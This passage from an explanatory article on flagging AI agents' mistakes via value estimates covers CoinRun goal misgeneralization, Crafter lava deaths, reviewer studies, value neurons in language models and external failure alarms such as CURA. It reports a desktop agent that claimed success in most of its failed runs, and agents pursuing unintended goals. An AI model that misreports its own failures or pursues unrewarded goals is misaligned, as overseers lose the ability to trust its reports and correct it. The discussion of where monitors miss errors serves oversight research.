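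The last row shows how much the explanation leaves out. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw failures by 31.8 percentage points, while removing the feature raised them by 12.4, or 39% as much. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Removing the feature also affected both the policy and the value estimate, which depend on the same layer, so the result shows that the feature helps the agent avoid buzzsaws, but not that the value estimate influences its actions.

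### Why the variety of training levels matters

Hilton and colleagues could find interpretable features only in agents that had trained on many different levels. They trained two agents for each number of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's eight main features made sense. Averaging their published figures gives:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
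|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All of these agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. In the agent trained on only 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps were left. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects. An overseer who watched this agent on familiar levels would have seen few sudden changes to investigate, although the agent failed more than a third of new levels.

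The team proposed that networks develop interpretable features for whatever varies enough in training. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the features they could identify corresponded to objects. They called this hypothesis "highly unproven". Their interpretability ratings were also rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess from an agent's value graphs how many levels it had trained on.

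### An agent that ignores the coin

In all of these levels, the coin was at the far end, next to a wall, so the agent could succeed in training by learning to reach either one. Hilton and colleagues noticed that this kind of overlap also makes attribution ambiguous. If the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

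In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a slightly different version of CoinRun and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided hazards skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The agent that Hilton and colleagues had published behaved the same way, even though it had a feature for coins.

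Success rates can hide this problem, because an agent often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

Langosco and colleagues also compared the agent's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When an agent mistakenly runs past the coin, its value estimate therefore gives no sign of the mistake and rises as the agent approaches the wall.

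The estimate could also remain high after the agent reaches the wall and finds no coin. If it stays at 0.95, the temporal-difference error is only about −0.001 per step until time runs out. Comparing the estimates with the coins collected would expose the problem, but an overseer who can count the coins doesn't need the value estimate to see that the agent is missing them.

The policy and the value head had learned different wrong goals. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right, and the value head had learned to favour being at the wall. A value-shift flag might have picked up the drop beyond the wall, but it would not have picked up the missed coin. A flag would work better if the value head had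 learned the correct goal and only the policy was wrong, because the estimate would then fall as the agent ran past the coin.

Other signals from inside the agent also came too late. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert program for help when it was uncertain which action to take. The agent asked most often at the end wall, after it had missed the coin, and asking at random times worked better.

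Trinh and colleagues then trained two programs to decide when the agent should get help. One received the game image and triggered help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal activity and triggered help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. The agent's activity therefore seems to contain little usable information about the coin. This can be consistent with Hilton and colleagues' finding of a coin feature, because an earlier layer can detect something that later layers discard.

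More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that standard training can produce a wrong goal if too few levels distinguish it from the right one. If 2% of levels have a moved coin and the agent hits half of those coins by accident, it loses only 1% of the available reward by ignoring coins.

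### An agent that walks into lava

A value estimate predicts only the reward the agent was trained on, so even a perfectly accurate estimate won't fall when the agent does something that people would reject but the reward doesn't penalise.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earned 1 point the first time it completed each of 22 tasks, such as collecting a diamond, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health rose or fell. Of 10,000 test episodes, 69% ended with the agent entering lava. Lava ended the episode without a penalty, whereas dying slowly of hunger or thirst would have reduced the agent's score as its health fell.

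Just before the agent entered the lava, its value estimate was negative in 72% of cases, and its food, water or energy was at two or below in 99%. Suppose the estimate was −0.1. Lava brings no reward and the value after the end of an episode is zero, so the temporal-difference error is

0 + 0 − (−0.1) = +0.1.

By the agent's own measure, dying was an improvement. A flag for falling values would have missed it.

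Naderi and colleagues conclude that the agent entered lava to avoid losing health. But its value estimates were close to zero for most of the later part of an episode, and the researchers don't compare these moments with similar ones when it stayed out of the lava. The agent may instead have had little reason to be careful once few rewards were left. After they added a penalty of 2 points for any death, a newly trained agent stopped behaving this way and did better on the two hardest tasks, but either explanation would predict that result.

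Crafter also shows why a flag should use the temporal-difference error instead of the raw change in value. The agent's estimate starts high and falls towards zero as it completes tasks, because fewer rewards remain. If the agent earns 1 point and its estimate falls by 1, the error is zero and nothing has gone wrong.

### When people cannot see the benefit

An overseer could also flag rises in value where people see no benefit, which would have caught many of the lava deaths if the threshold had been low enough. This would work less well in CoinRun, where the value estimate also rises towards the end of a level when the agent is playing correctly, so the reviewer would have to notice that the coin was somewhere else.

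Such a flag would also pick out good decisions that people don't yet understand. AlphaGo's win estimate rose after the apparent blunder in game 5, and human judges later agreed that its position was good. The reviewer needs to find out what reward the agent expects and whether people want it too.

One way to find out what a value estimate depends on is to change the situation and see whether the estimate changes. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 moments when the agent was facing a diamond and held the iron pickaxe needed to collect it, then removed the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 95.6% of cases, the estimate was highest with both present, which suggests that the agent had learned when a diamond was worth something. In a similar test, the agent valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.3% of cases.

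Comparing CoinRun images with and without a coin is the same kind of test, and the value head failed it. An overseer could run this test before deployment by removing the intended goal from the image and checking that the value estimate falls. Passing would not prove that the policy pursues the same goal, as the permeable wall example showed. The test can also mislead if the replacement itself affects the estimate. The stone that Naderi and colleagues substituted for diamonds might do this, because the agent can also mine stone.

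### Value drops when robots make mistakes

Work on robots has tested whether value estimates fall at the right time when the goal is correct. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained a value function alongside a robot policy to predict how many steps remained before success. In the two episodes they graphed, one of them a successful folding task, the value drops at visible mistakes, but two examples can't show how often this happens.

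*RoboValue* tested separate models that score a robot's progress from video, comparing when each model's largest fall in value began with when the error began. The most accurate model that had seen no demonstration of the task was off by an average of 25% of the episode's length. In one example, another model's value fell near the real error, but it had fallen by more earlier, while the robot was working normally. Some values also recovered even though the error had not been corrected.

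The way a value function is trained can prevent it from falling sharply. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) describes a monitor for a sandwich-making robot. When a disturbance caused the robot to skip the lettuce, the monitor's progress value barely moved, but a separate failure output rose to its maximum. The progress value was trained on targets that changed by at most about 1% every half second, so after a mistake a target takes ten seconds to fall by 18%.

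The failure output had learned from records of when mistakes began and ended. Adding records of when human operators took control raised the share of mistakes it flagged before the operator reacted from 35% to 95%, and the median warning time from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds. These results allow false alarms on 5% of normal frames, or about seven in a 73-second episode without mistakes. An alert had to last more than one frame to count. Sa and colleagues measured the warning time from the moment the operator took over, and they acknowledge that the predictions still lag the actual failure by several seconds.

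A value function can give earlier warning when a mistake has a visible cause it has learned to recognise. In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026), a value function predicted failure as soon as a robot gripped a part badly, before the part could slip. In one episode the bad grip held and the robot succeeded, so the warning was false. When a part slipped unexpectedly, the value function could respond only as the slip happened.

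## Do value-based flags help human reviewers?

Even if a value estimate drops at the right moment, flagging the drop improves oversight only if the person who sees the flag then makes a better decision. Most experiments on this have used value estimates to choose which moments of an agent's behaviour to show people, and then tested what those people had learned about the agent as a whole. Learning about an agent's overall behaviour is easier than catching its individual mistakes.

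### Scoring moments by how much the choice matters

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score a situation by the gap between the agent's best and worst action values:

importance = highest Q(s,a) − lowest Q(s,a).

The HIGHLIGHTS program runs the agent through 50 games and keeps the five highest-scoring situations. It shows each one in a 40-step clip, about 30 steps of which come before the situation.

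Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one instead:

criticality = highest Q(s,a) − average Q(s,a).

A critical state is one where this number exceeds a chosen threshold, which means acting at random would be much worse than acting well. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the definition of the term varied across eight works.

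Both scores compare actions at a single moment, so neither measures a value shift. The table shows both scores for a self-driving car, using invented action values. Each value is the car's estimated probability of finishing its trip safely.

| Situation | Brake | Keep speed | Move left | Move right | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead stops suddenly | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
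| There is a barrier on the right | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| The car brakes on a road that looks clear | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| The road is empty | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The sudden stop gets the highest score on both measures, but any driver would brake there, so a reviewer has nothing to investigate. The barrier gets the same importance score only because one of the four actions is terrible. For this reason, Amir and Amir warn that their measure may not suit agents with many possible actions. In chess, for example, most positions allow some move that loses a valuable piece.

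A passenger would want an explanation for the third situation, which scores low on both measures. The car brakes when the passenger expects it to keep speed, and braking has an estimated value 0.12 higher, so comparing the two values would flag the situation. In the first situation, the passenger also expects braking, so the difference is zero.

Both scores also depend on the agent recognising that something is at stake. If the car had never learned that a fallen power cable is dangerous, its four values near the cable might look like those for the empty road. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may fail to recognise situations that people consider important.

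### What people learned from the clips

Amir and Amir tested their HIGHLIGHTS clips on three versions of a Pac-Man agent, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. In the first experiment, 40 people watched clips of two versions at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a small bonus if they picked the stronger one. Each person did this with HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and clips from the start of play. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips.

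The advantage over random clips was statistically clear only for the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. In a second experiment, with 48 people, it was clear for every pair. A variant that avoids showing similar situations helped further with the closest pair.

Participants' confidence did not reliably increase with their accuracy. In the first experiment, they judged the middle pair more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who watch a short summary don't realise what it leaves out.

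Huang and colleagues asked people when they would take control, which is closer to an overseer's job. They trained two policies to steer a car through highway traffic, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The policies crashed about equally often, once per 700 steps for the first and once per 640 for the second, but the less trained one failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, a minute of ordinary driving, or randomly chosen moments. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations.

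Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. They had learned something about which policy to trust, but the analysis pooled seven critical situations, so it doesn't show that they picked the moments when the car was about to fail. They were also less inclined than the other groups to take over from either policy, which is dangerous in situations where the worse policy fails.

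In another experiment, Huang and colleagues showed 72 people hand-assembled sets of critical states from the game Pong, some with planted errors. Participants trusted the agent much less after seeing it take a wrong action. Leaving an important state out of the set did not significantly reduce their trust. Almost half of the people who had seen the agent act correctly in similar situations still chose to take control when the ball was close.

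### Looking for a fault in the agent

A capable agent usually performs well in the moments it rates as important. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that clips with the largest value gaps represent an agent's best performance, and proposes other criteria to reveal the agent's limitations. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), clips with large value gaps can also make two agents of very different ability look alike if both act similarly in those moments.

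*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) tested HIGHLIGHTS on an agent with a planted fault. The agent drove a simulated car normally until the car was in the second lane and above another car on the screen. From then on, it tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two example videos, proposed explanations for the change, and checked their explanations with one of two tools. Five could page through 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips, sorted by importance. The other eight could search for clips by describing a situation, such as starting in a particular lane behind another car.

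Four of the five students with HIGHLIGHTS had the right trigger among their first ideas, but only one gave it as a final answer. Three rejected it for a broader answer that was only partly right. In the search group, two of the eight had the right trigger at first and four had it at the end.

The groups are too small for a reliable comparison, but the students' complaints suggest what went wrong. The clips tended to show moments close to crashes and did not always include the trigger. Driving in the second lane is harmless in itself, so the action values there may have been nearly equal until a collision was close. Students also had no way to look for counterexamples, and one said that even 100 videos would not help "because I need to refute".

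Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, chose clips without using the agent's value estimates. Their simulated car drove well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost one. They trained a simple model on five episodes at a time and scored each set by how well the model predicted the car's actions elsewhere. In a study of 160 people, those who saw a high-scoring set were better at choosing in which of two situations a human should take over than those who saw a low-scoring set (p = 0.02). This shows that the choice of clips can affect decisions about when to intervene, but not whether this method is better than HIGHLIGHTS, because the study didn't compare them.

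Asking people which summary they prefer is a poor substitute for such a test. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), 192 people compared HIGHLIGHTS clips with summaries written by a language model. About three-quarters preferred the written summaries, but participants were not significantly better at matching those to the right agent than they were with the clips.

### Reviewers who check the wrong thing

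A flag can direct a reviewer to a decision, but the reviewer still has to find out what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed 36 people through six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the supplied checks but broke one of the written requirements. In two others, the checks failed and a comment exposed the problem. The code in the remaining two was correct.

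Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a recorded outcome:

| How the review ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Further checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
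| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, code meant to keep a running total of a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect in 35 of the 71 attempts, so Dissanayake and colleagues go too far when they conclude that participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced it. In the other 36 attempts, participants usually did some extra checking, but not the kind that would have exposed the defect.

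Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. Their average rating was between 3.9 and 4.3 out of 5 in both halves of the study, whether or not they succeeded, while the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of the failed attempts. Time spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the rest.

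None of the participants had a value-based flag or any of the automatic alarms that researchers are developing for language-model agents. In 34 of the 43 failures in the table, the participant never produced evidence of the defect, but in 28 of those 34 they had already gone beyond the compulsory check. A warning to look more carefully might only have led these participants to run additional generic tests, when they needed to know what to test.

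The effect of a warning may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, of which 20 are serious errors. A flag catches 80% of the errors and wrongly marks 2% of the other decisions. Reviewers then receive

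0.80 × 20 = 16 real errors and 0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200 false alarms.

About 7% of the flagged decisions are errors, and four errors never reach a reviewer. The flag is still far better than chance, because 216 decisions picked at random would contain 0.4 errors on average.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they receive. If they succeed 39% of the time, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did with silent defects, they will deal with about six of the 20. They will also see 12 or 13 false alarms for every real error, so their attention may fade. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. If the success rate fell to the 9% seen after an intervening correct task, reviewers would deal with only one or two of the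 errors.

Reviewers can also overrule good decisions. If they do this in 10% of the false alarms, they will make 20 needless interventions, more than the number of errors the flag caught. The Pong experiment suggests that the rate may be higher than 10% in tense moments, which importance scores select.

At 10.8 minutes each, the 216 reviews take about 39 hours. If a better flag caught the same 16 errors but marked only 0.5% of the other decisions, it would raise about 50 false alarms. About one flagged decision in four would then be a real error, and the reviews would take about 12 hours.

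### What to show with the flag

Showing reviewers a case where two versions of an agent score very differently can help them notice a harmful update. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct an agent in a simple grid world and then, in most groups, decide whether to accept an updated version. One group watched the old and new versions side by side on the board where they had given their corrections, and another watched them on a board where the two versions' scores differed most. When the update made the agent worse overall, the second group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the first.

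Solomon and colleagues chose these boards using the true scores. An overseer who has only the agent's value estimates might choose a misleading contrast. Comparing two agents is also not quite the same as comparing two actions. Still, a reviewer who sees only the chosen action has to guess what the agent rejected.

The reviewer also needs to know what the agent expects to happen next. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people preferred explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave ample information, though the study didn't measure whether they made better decisions. The grandmasters who improved at AlphaZero's puzzles had studied its preferred lines of play, not just its first moves.

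In the invented example of the car that brakes on a clear road, a reviewer given only a flag would see an empty road. The values of 0.90 for braking and 0.78 for keeping speed would show the estimated gain from braking. With a predicted continuation in which a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van, the reviewer could check the recording for the van. If there is no van, the car may have reacted to something that wasn't there, as the CoinRun agent did with its imaginary buzzsaw.

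Some of the context a reviewer needs comes before the flag. AlphaGo's win estimate dropped sharply eight moves after its mistake in game 4, so a recording that began at the drop would have missed the mistake. The students who used HIGHLIGHTS asked to see more of what led up to each important moment. A search tool like the one Amitai and colleagues built would also let a reviewer find other occasions when the car braked on a clear road, as well as similar roads where it did not.

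## Value signals inside language models and alarms for the agents built on them

Go and chess programs such as KataGo use a value estimate to choose their moves, so anyone who runs them can log it. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which requires only a probability for each possible next token. It usually has no value head to produce a value estimate.

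Some developers train a separate value model alongside the language model, as in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. But according to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), practitioners have moved away from PPO because accurate value models are difficult and expensive to train at the scale of language models. A common replacement has the language model answer the same question several times and compares each result with the group's average. This method never estimates the value of a half-finished answer, so an overseer who wants that estimate usually has to extract it from the model's internal activity.

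Value is easy to define for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems. The situation s is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and V(s) is the probability that the model reaches a correct answer if it continues from s. Researchers can measure V(s) by having the model continue from s many times and counting the successes. This is too slow for routine monitoring, but researchers can use the results to judge faster estimates, much as they use tablebases in chess.

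### Value models that miss the turning points

VinePPO, a training method from 2024, used these repeated continuations in place of a learned value model. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, note that this improved training but takes a lot of computation as answers get longer. Later researchers returned to learned value models and studied why they fail. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that during PPO training on long reasoning problems, the model's answers soon became much shorter and less accurate, and links this collapse to biases in the value model.

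Li and colleagues found a fault that matters more for flagging. Within a single answer, the true chance of success often jumps or collapses from one step to the next, while the value model's prediction stays nearly level. They call this value flattening and suggest two causes. The first is that training compares the prediction at every token with the same final result R, which is 1 or 0. If an answer has T tokens, the predictions are v₁ to v_T and their mean is v̄, then

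average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v_t − v̄)².

The last term penalises any variation within the answer. This would do no harm with unlimited data, because the average result of many continuations from one point is the correct value there, but training normally uses only one continuation from each point. The second cause is that neighbouring points differ by a single token, so training on them adjusts the value model in almost the same direction and makes its predictions more alike.

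During standard training, the value model became better at telling successful answers from failed ones, while its predictions varied less within each answer. An overseer could use such a model to rank finished answers, but not to find the step where an answer went wrong. When Li and colleagues trained the value model on only three well-separated points per answer, its mean squared error fell by 36% at 30% of the way through the answer, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%.

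In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a value model's predictions move in the right direction. They measured the chance of success at several points in each answer and checked whether the predictions rose and fell with it. The two moved in the same direction 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% by the end, when guessing would give 50%. In one example, when the language model wrongly concluded that an equation had a single solution, the measured chance of success fell by 99 percentage points, but the value model's prediction rose by almost 4.

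The alternative that Wang and colleagues propose comes from Bayes' rule. If the odds of success are V/(1 − V), then each new step changes them by

new odds = old odds × (probability of the step in successful continuations) / (probability of the step in failed ones).

Suppose the chance of success is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the model writes a step that is 20 times as common in failed continuations as in successful ones. The odds fall to 1 to 5, a 17% chance. The new value model learns to estimate the logarithm of this frequency ratio for each step and adds up the estimates, instead of predicting each value separately.

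With the language model held fixed, the new value model got the direction of change right 52.71% of the time, slightly more often than a standard one trained with the same loss (50.70%). On changes that stood out from the sampling noise, the new model was right 53.94% of the time and the standard one 51.14%. Yet using the new model in training raised average scores on reasoning benchmarks by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO in two language models. Training can benefit from such a weak signal because it combines it over an enormous number of tokens, but a reviewer looking at one flagged step at a time would learn almost nothing from it. These experiments used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, so value models for larger systems may do better.

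### Reading expected success from a few neurons

A language model's activations may contain information that a separate value model fails to learn. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to extract this information. Each probe was a small two-layer network that estimated value from the activations of one layer. Training minimised the squared temporal-difference errors over each answer.

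Xu and colleagues then looked for the neurons that mattered most, where a neuron is one entry in the layer's list of activations. They ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them, removed the lowest-ranked ones from the probe's input and measured the probe's accuracy again. Accuracy hardly fell even when less than 1% of the neurons remained. They call these remaining neurons value neurons.

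Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Reading the value neurons before the model began its answer gave an average AUC of 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.52. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted success better than the value neurons did on both benchmarks. The researchers used the best pruning level for each result, which may somewhat overstate the value neurons' accuracy. At the end of the answer the AUC was mostly above 0.8, but an overseer who wants to intervene needs the estimate earlier.

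To find out whether the neurons do anything, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in a single layer to zero and gave the model mathematics problems. Its accuracy was normally 75.2%. Averaged over four layers tested one at a time, it fell to 20.3%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. The strongest of the other comparisons, which used an established method for finding important neurons, lowered it to 65.8%. The damage was mostly confined to reasoning, as these results from the second layer show:

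| Benchmark | Type of task | Normal accuracy | With value neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Recalling facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

These effects are large, but they don't establish that the neurons represent expected reward. The CoinRun agent's value estimate played no part in its choice of actions, so deleting that output would not have made it play worse. If deleting value neurons ruins a model's reasoning, the neurons must do something besides represent expected reward, and that other function might explain the whole effect. Reasoning answers also tend to be longer than factual ones, so a small fault has more chances to make them wrong. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and warn that the selected neurons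 may overlap with those that simply have large activations, and that another training run of the probe might select different ones.

The neurons transferred to some extent. Xu and colleagues found them in four models and in tasks that included coding and following instructions. All the neurons set to zero in the table came from a probe trained on mathematics. The neurons' positions overlapped far more than expected by chance across three datasets. They also overlapped between two models trained from the same base model, which is less surprising because the models started out identical.

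### Neurons that follow changes in the chance of success

Xu and colleagues also looked for a signal that responds to changes in value, which a value-shift flag needs. They divided answers into paragraphs, measured the chance of success at each boundary by generating repeated continuations, and trained a second probe to predict the change between boundaries. A small set of neurons was again enough for this prediction. The researchers named these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. In one published example, a neuron's activity dropped when the model made a logical error, and in another it peaked at two important steps in a correct solution.

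When the model wrote four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one this probe scored highest, average accuracy on mathematics problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for using the model's own estimate of whether each candidate was correct. The probe's scores are therefore useful for judging individual steps, even though the value models that Wang and colleagues tested barely beat chance. One likely reason is that the probe was trained directly on measured changes in value, which take many continuations to obtain, while the value models were trained only on final results.

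Xu and colleagues also trained and evaluated the probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points, which made the test easier than real oversight would be. An overseer's flag would have to check every paragraph, and most of its false alarms would come from the ordinary paragraphs that this test left out.

### A probe that keeps up with training

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* to replace the value model during training. Their method, POISE, is a linear probe that predicts how often the language model succeeds on a question. It uses the model's activations at the end of the question and at the end of its reasoning, along with measures of how uncertain the model was about each token. On held-out questions, the probe was competitive with a separate value model as large as the language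 model, and often more accurate.

A probe can become outdated as the model changes, so Choi and colleagues retrained theirs at every step on recent answers. During one training run, the model's average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65, while the probe's average error against newly sampled results stayed between 0.28 and 0.33. Some of that error comes from noise in the results. A model trained with POISE averaged 58.1% over 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for one trained with a leading method that compares groups of answers.

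POISE gives one estimate per question, so it can't show a drop in the middle of an answer. It would help an overseer choose which tasks to watch, but not which steps to examine. As future work, Choi and colleagues suggest tracking how the estimate changes between turns of a long task.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) explains that a predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks, but someone watching a running agent needs to know whether that particular run is going wrong. A value shift helps here because subtracting the earlier estimate removes much of the effect of the task's difficulty.

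### An alarm that watches an agent from outside

An overseer of an agent built on a language model may not have access to its activations. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) found in *CURA* that the obvious substitute, the agent's own report, was almost useless for detecting failure. Their agent operated a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. On 361 tasks it scored 82.9, above the human reference of 72.4, and it failed to complete 71 of the tasks. It ended 64 of those 71 runs by claiming success, and it never used the action provided for reporting failure. It was often franker in the reasoning it wrote while working, with remarks such as "Wait, I've been going in circles."

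CURA is an alarm that uses only what an outside observer could record. At each step it combines six signals, including phrases that suggest a change of approach, the number of tokens written, unusual timing, and screens that differ from what successful runs would lead it to predict. Each signal is measured against its normal level, and their sum is S_t. The alarm then accumulates the excess:

W_t = the larger of 0 and (W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5).

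The alarm fires when W reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 in the main test. One odd step therefore rarely triggers it, but if S stays at 2.5, W rises by 2 per step and the alarm fires on the ninth step. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, so that they could be 95% confident that at most 10% of such runs would trigger the alarm.

At this setting, the alarm fired in 42.3% of the failed runs and 6.6% of the successful ones, or about 30 real alarms and 19 false ones. The real alarms came a median of 31 steps before the run ended. If 1% of the runs had failed instead of a fifth, about 6% of the alarms would have been real.

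Much of the warning comes from failing runs lasting longer. On complete runs, the total number of tokens had an AUC of 0.802, and CURA's 0.828 was not significantly better. CURA did better during runs, catching 41% of failures in a held-out test with the 10% budget, compared with 34% for an alarm based on tokens alone. With a 5% budget, CURA had no advantage.

The alarm caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, 22% in web browsing, and none in the media player or in document editing. In the failures it missed, the agent typically finished quickly and confidently. In one case, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about the formatting the task required. A value estimate might also miss this failure if the network that produced it had learned the same wrong assumptions.

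### Do internal signals beat external alarms?

A search found no study that runs an internal value estimate and an external alarm such as CURA on the same agent. The nearest comparison it found is in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), which studied agents handling customer requests for an airline and a shop. Naagarajan and Streif recorded each agent's activations just before each action and measured how many standard deviations they were from the average over successful runs. They scored each run by its most unusual step.

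| Signal | AUC for detecting failed runs |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations from successful runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.433 |

The internal signal ranked first, but it measures how unusual the activity is rather than predicting success. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of run length, its AUC fell to 0.679. On failures without any tool error, it was 0.624. A probe trained on the outcomes of runs, which is closer to a value estimate, did worse than the simple distance. The comparison scores whole runs, so it doesn't show which signal would give the earlier warning. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites work in which probes on the first round of a task predicted failure well before the agent's behaviour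 did, which is a reason to test how early each signal gives warning.

Naagarajan and Streif's data also raise a problem for any flag that looks for a sudden drop in value. They replayed 596 failed runs to find the step after which the goal was no longer reachable, and only 66 runs had one. In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. Its chance of finishing may have declined gradually or been low from the start, so there may be no single bad decision that a value shift would mark. The share of failures with such a step varies widely between settings, and was 87% for one agent doing telecom support.

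### When stepping in would help

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens after an alarm. A stronger model inspected the run and could send a correction or force a new plan. With a more sensitive threshold, the alarm fired in 38 of 70 reruns of failed tasks, and 23 of the 70 tasks then succeeded. But it had also fired in 46 runs that were succeeding, and when the team reran those tasks with the same help available, 8 failed. Some of these may have failed by chance, because reruns vary, but the 8 failures reduced the net gain from 23 tasks to 15.

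An accurate prediction of failure doesn't settle whether to intervene. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the benefit of an intervention as

benefit = value after intervening − value if the agent continues.

A failure prediction covers only the second term. The table gives an invented example in which success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing the task to a stronger model costs 0.05:

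| | Chance of success if the agent continues | Chance after a handover | Value of continuing | Value of a handover | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 20% | 90% | −0.60 | 0.75 | Hand over |
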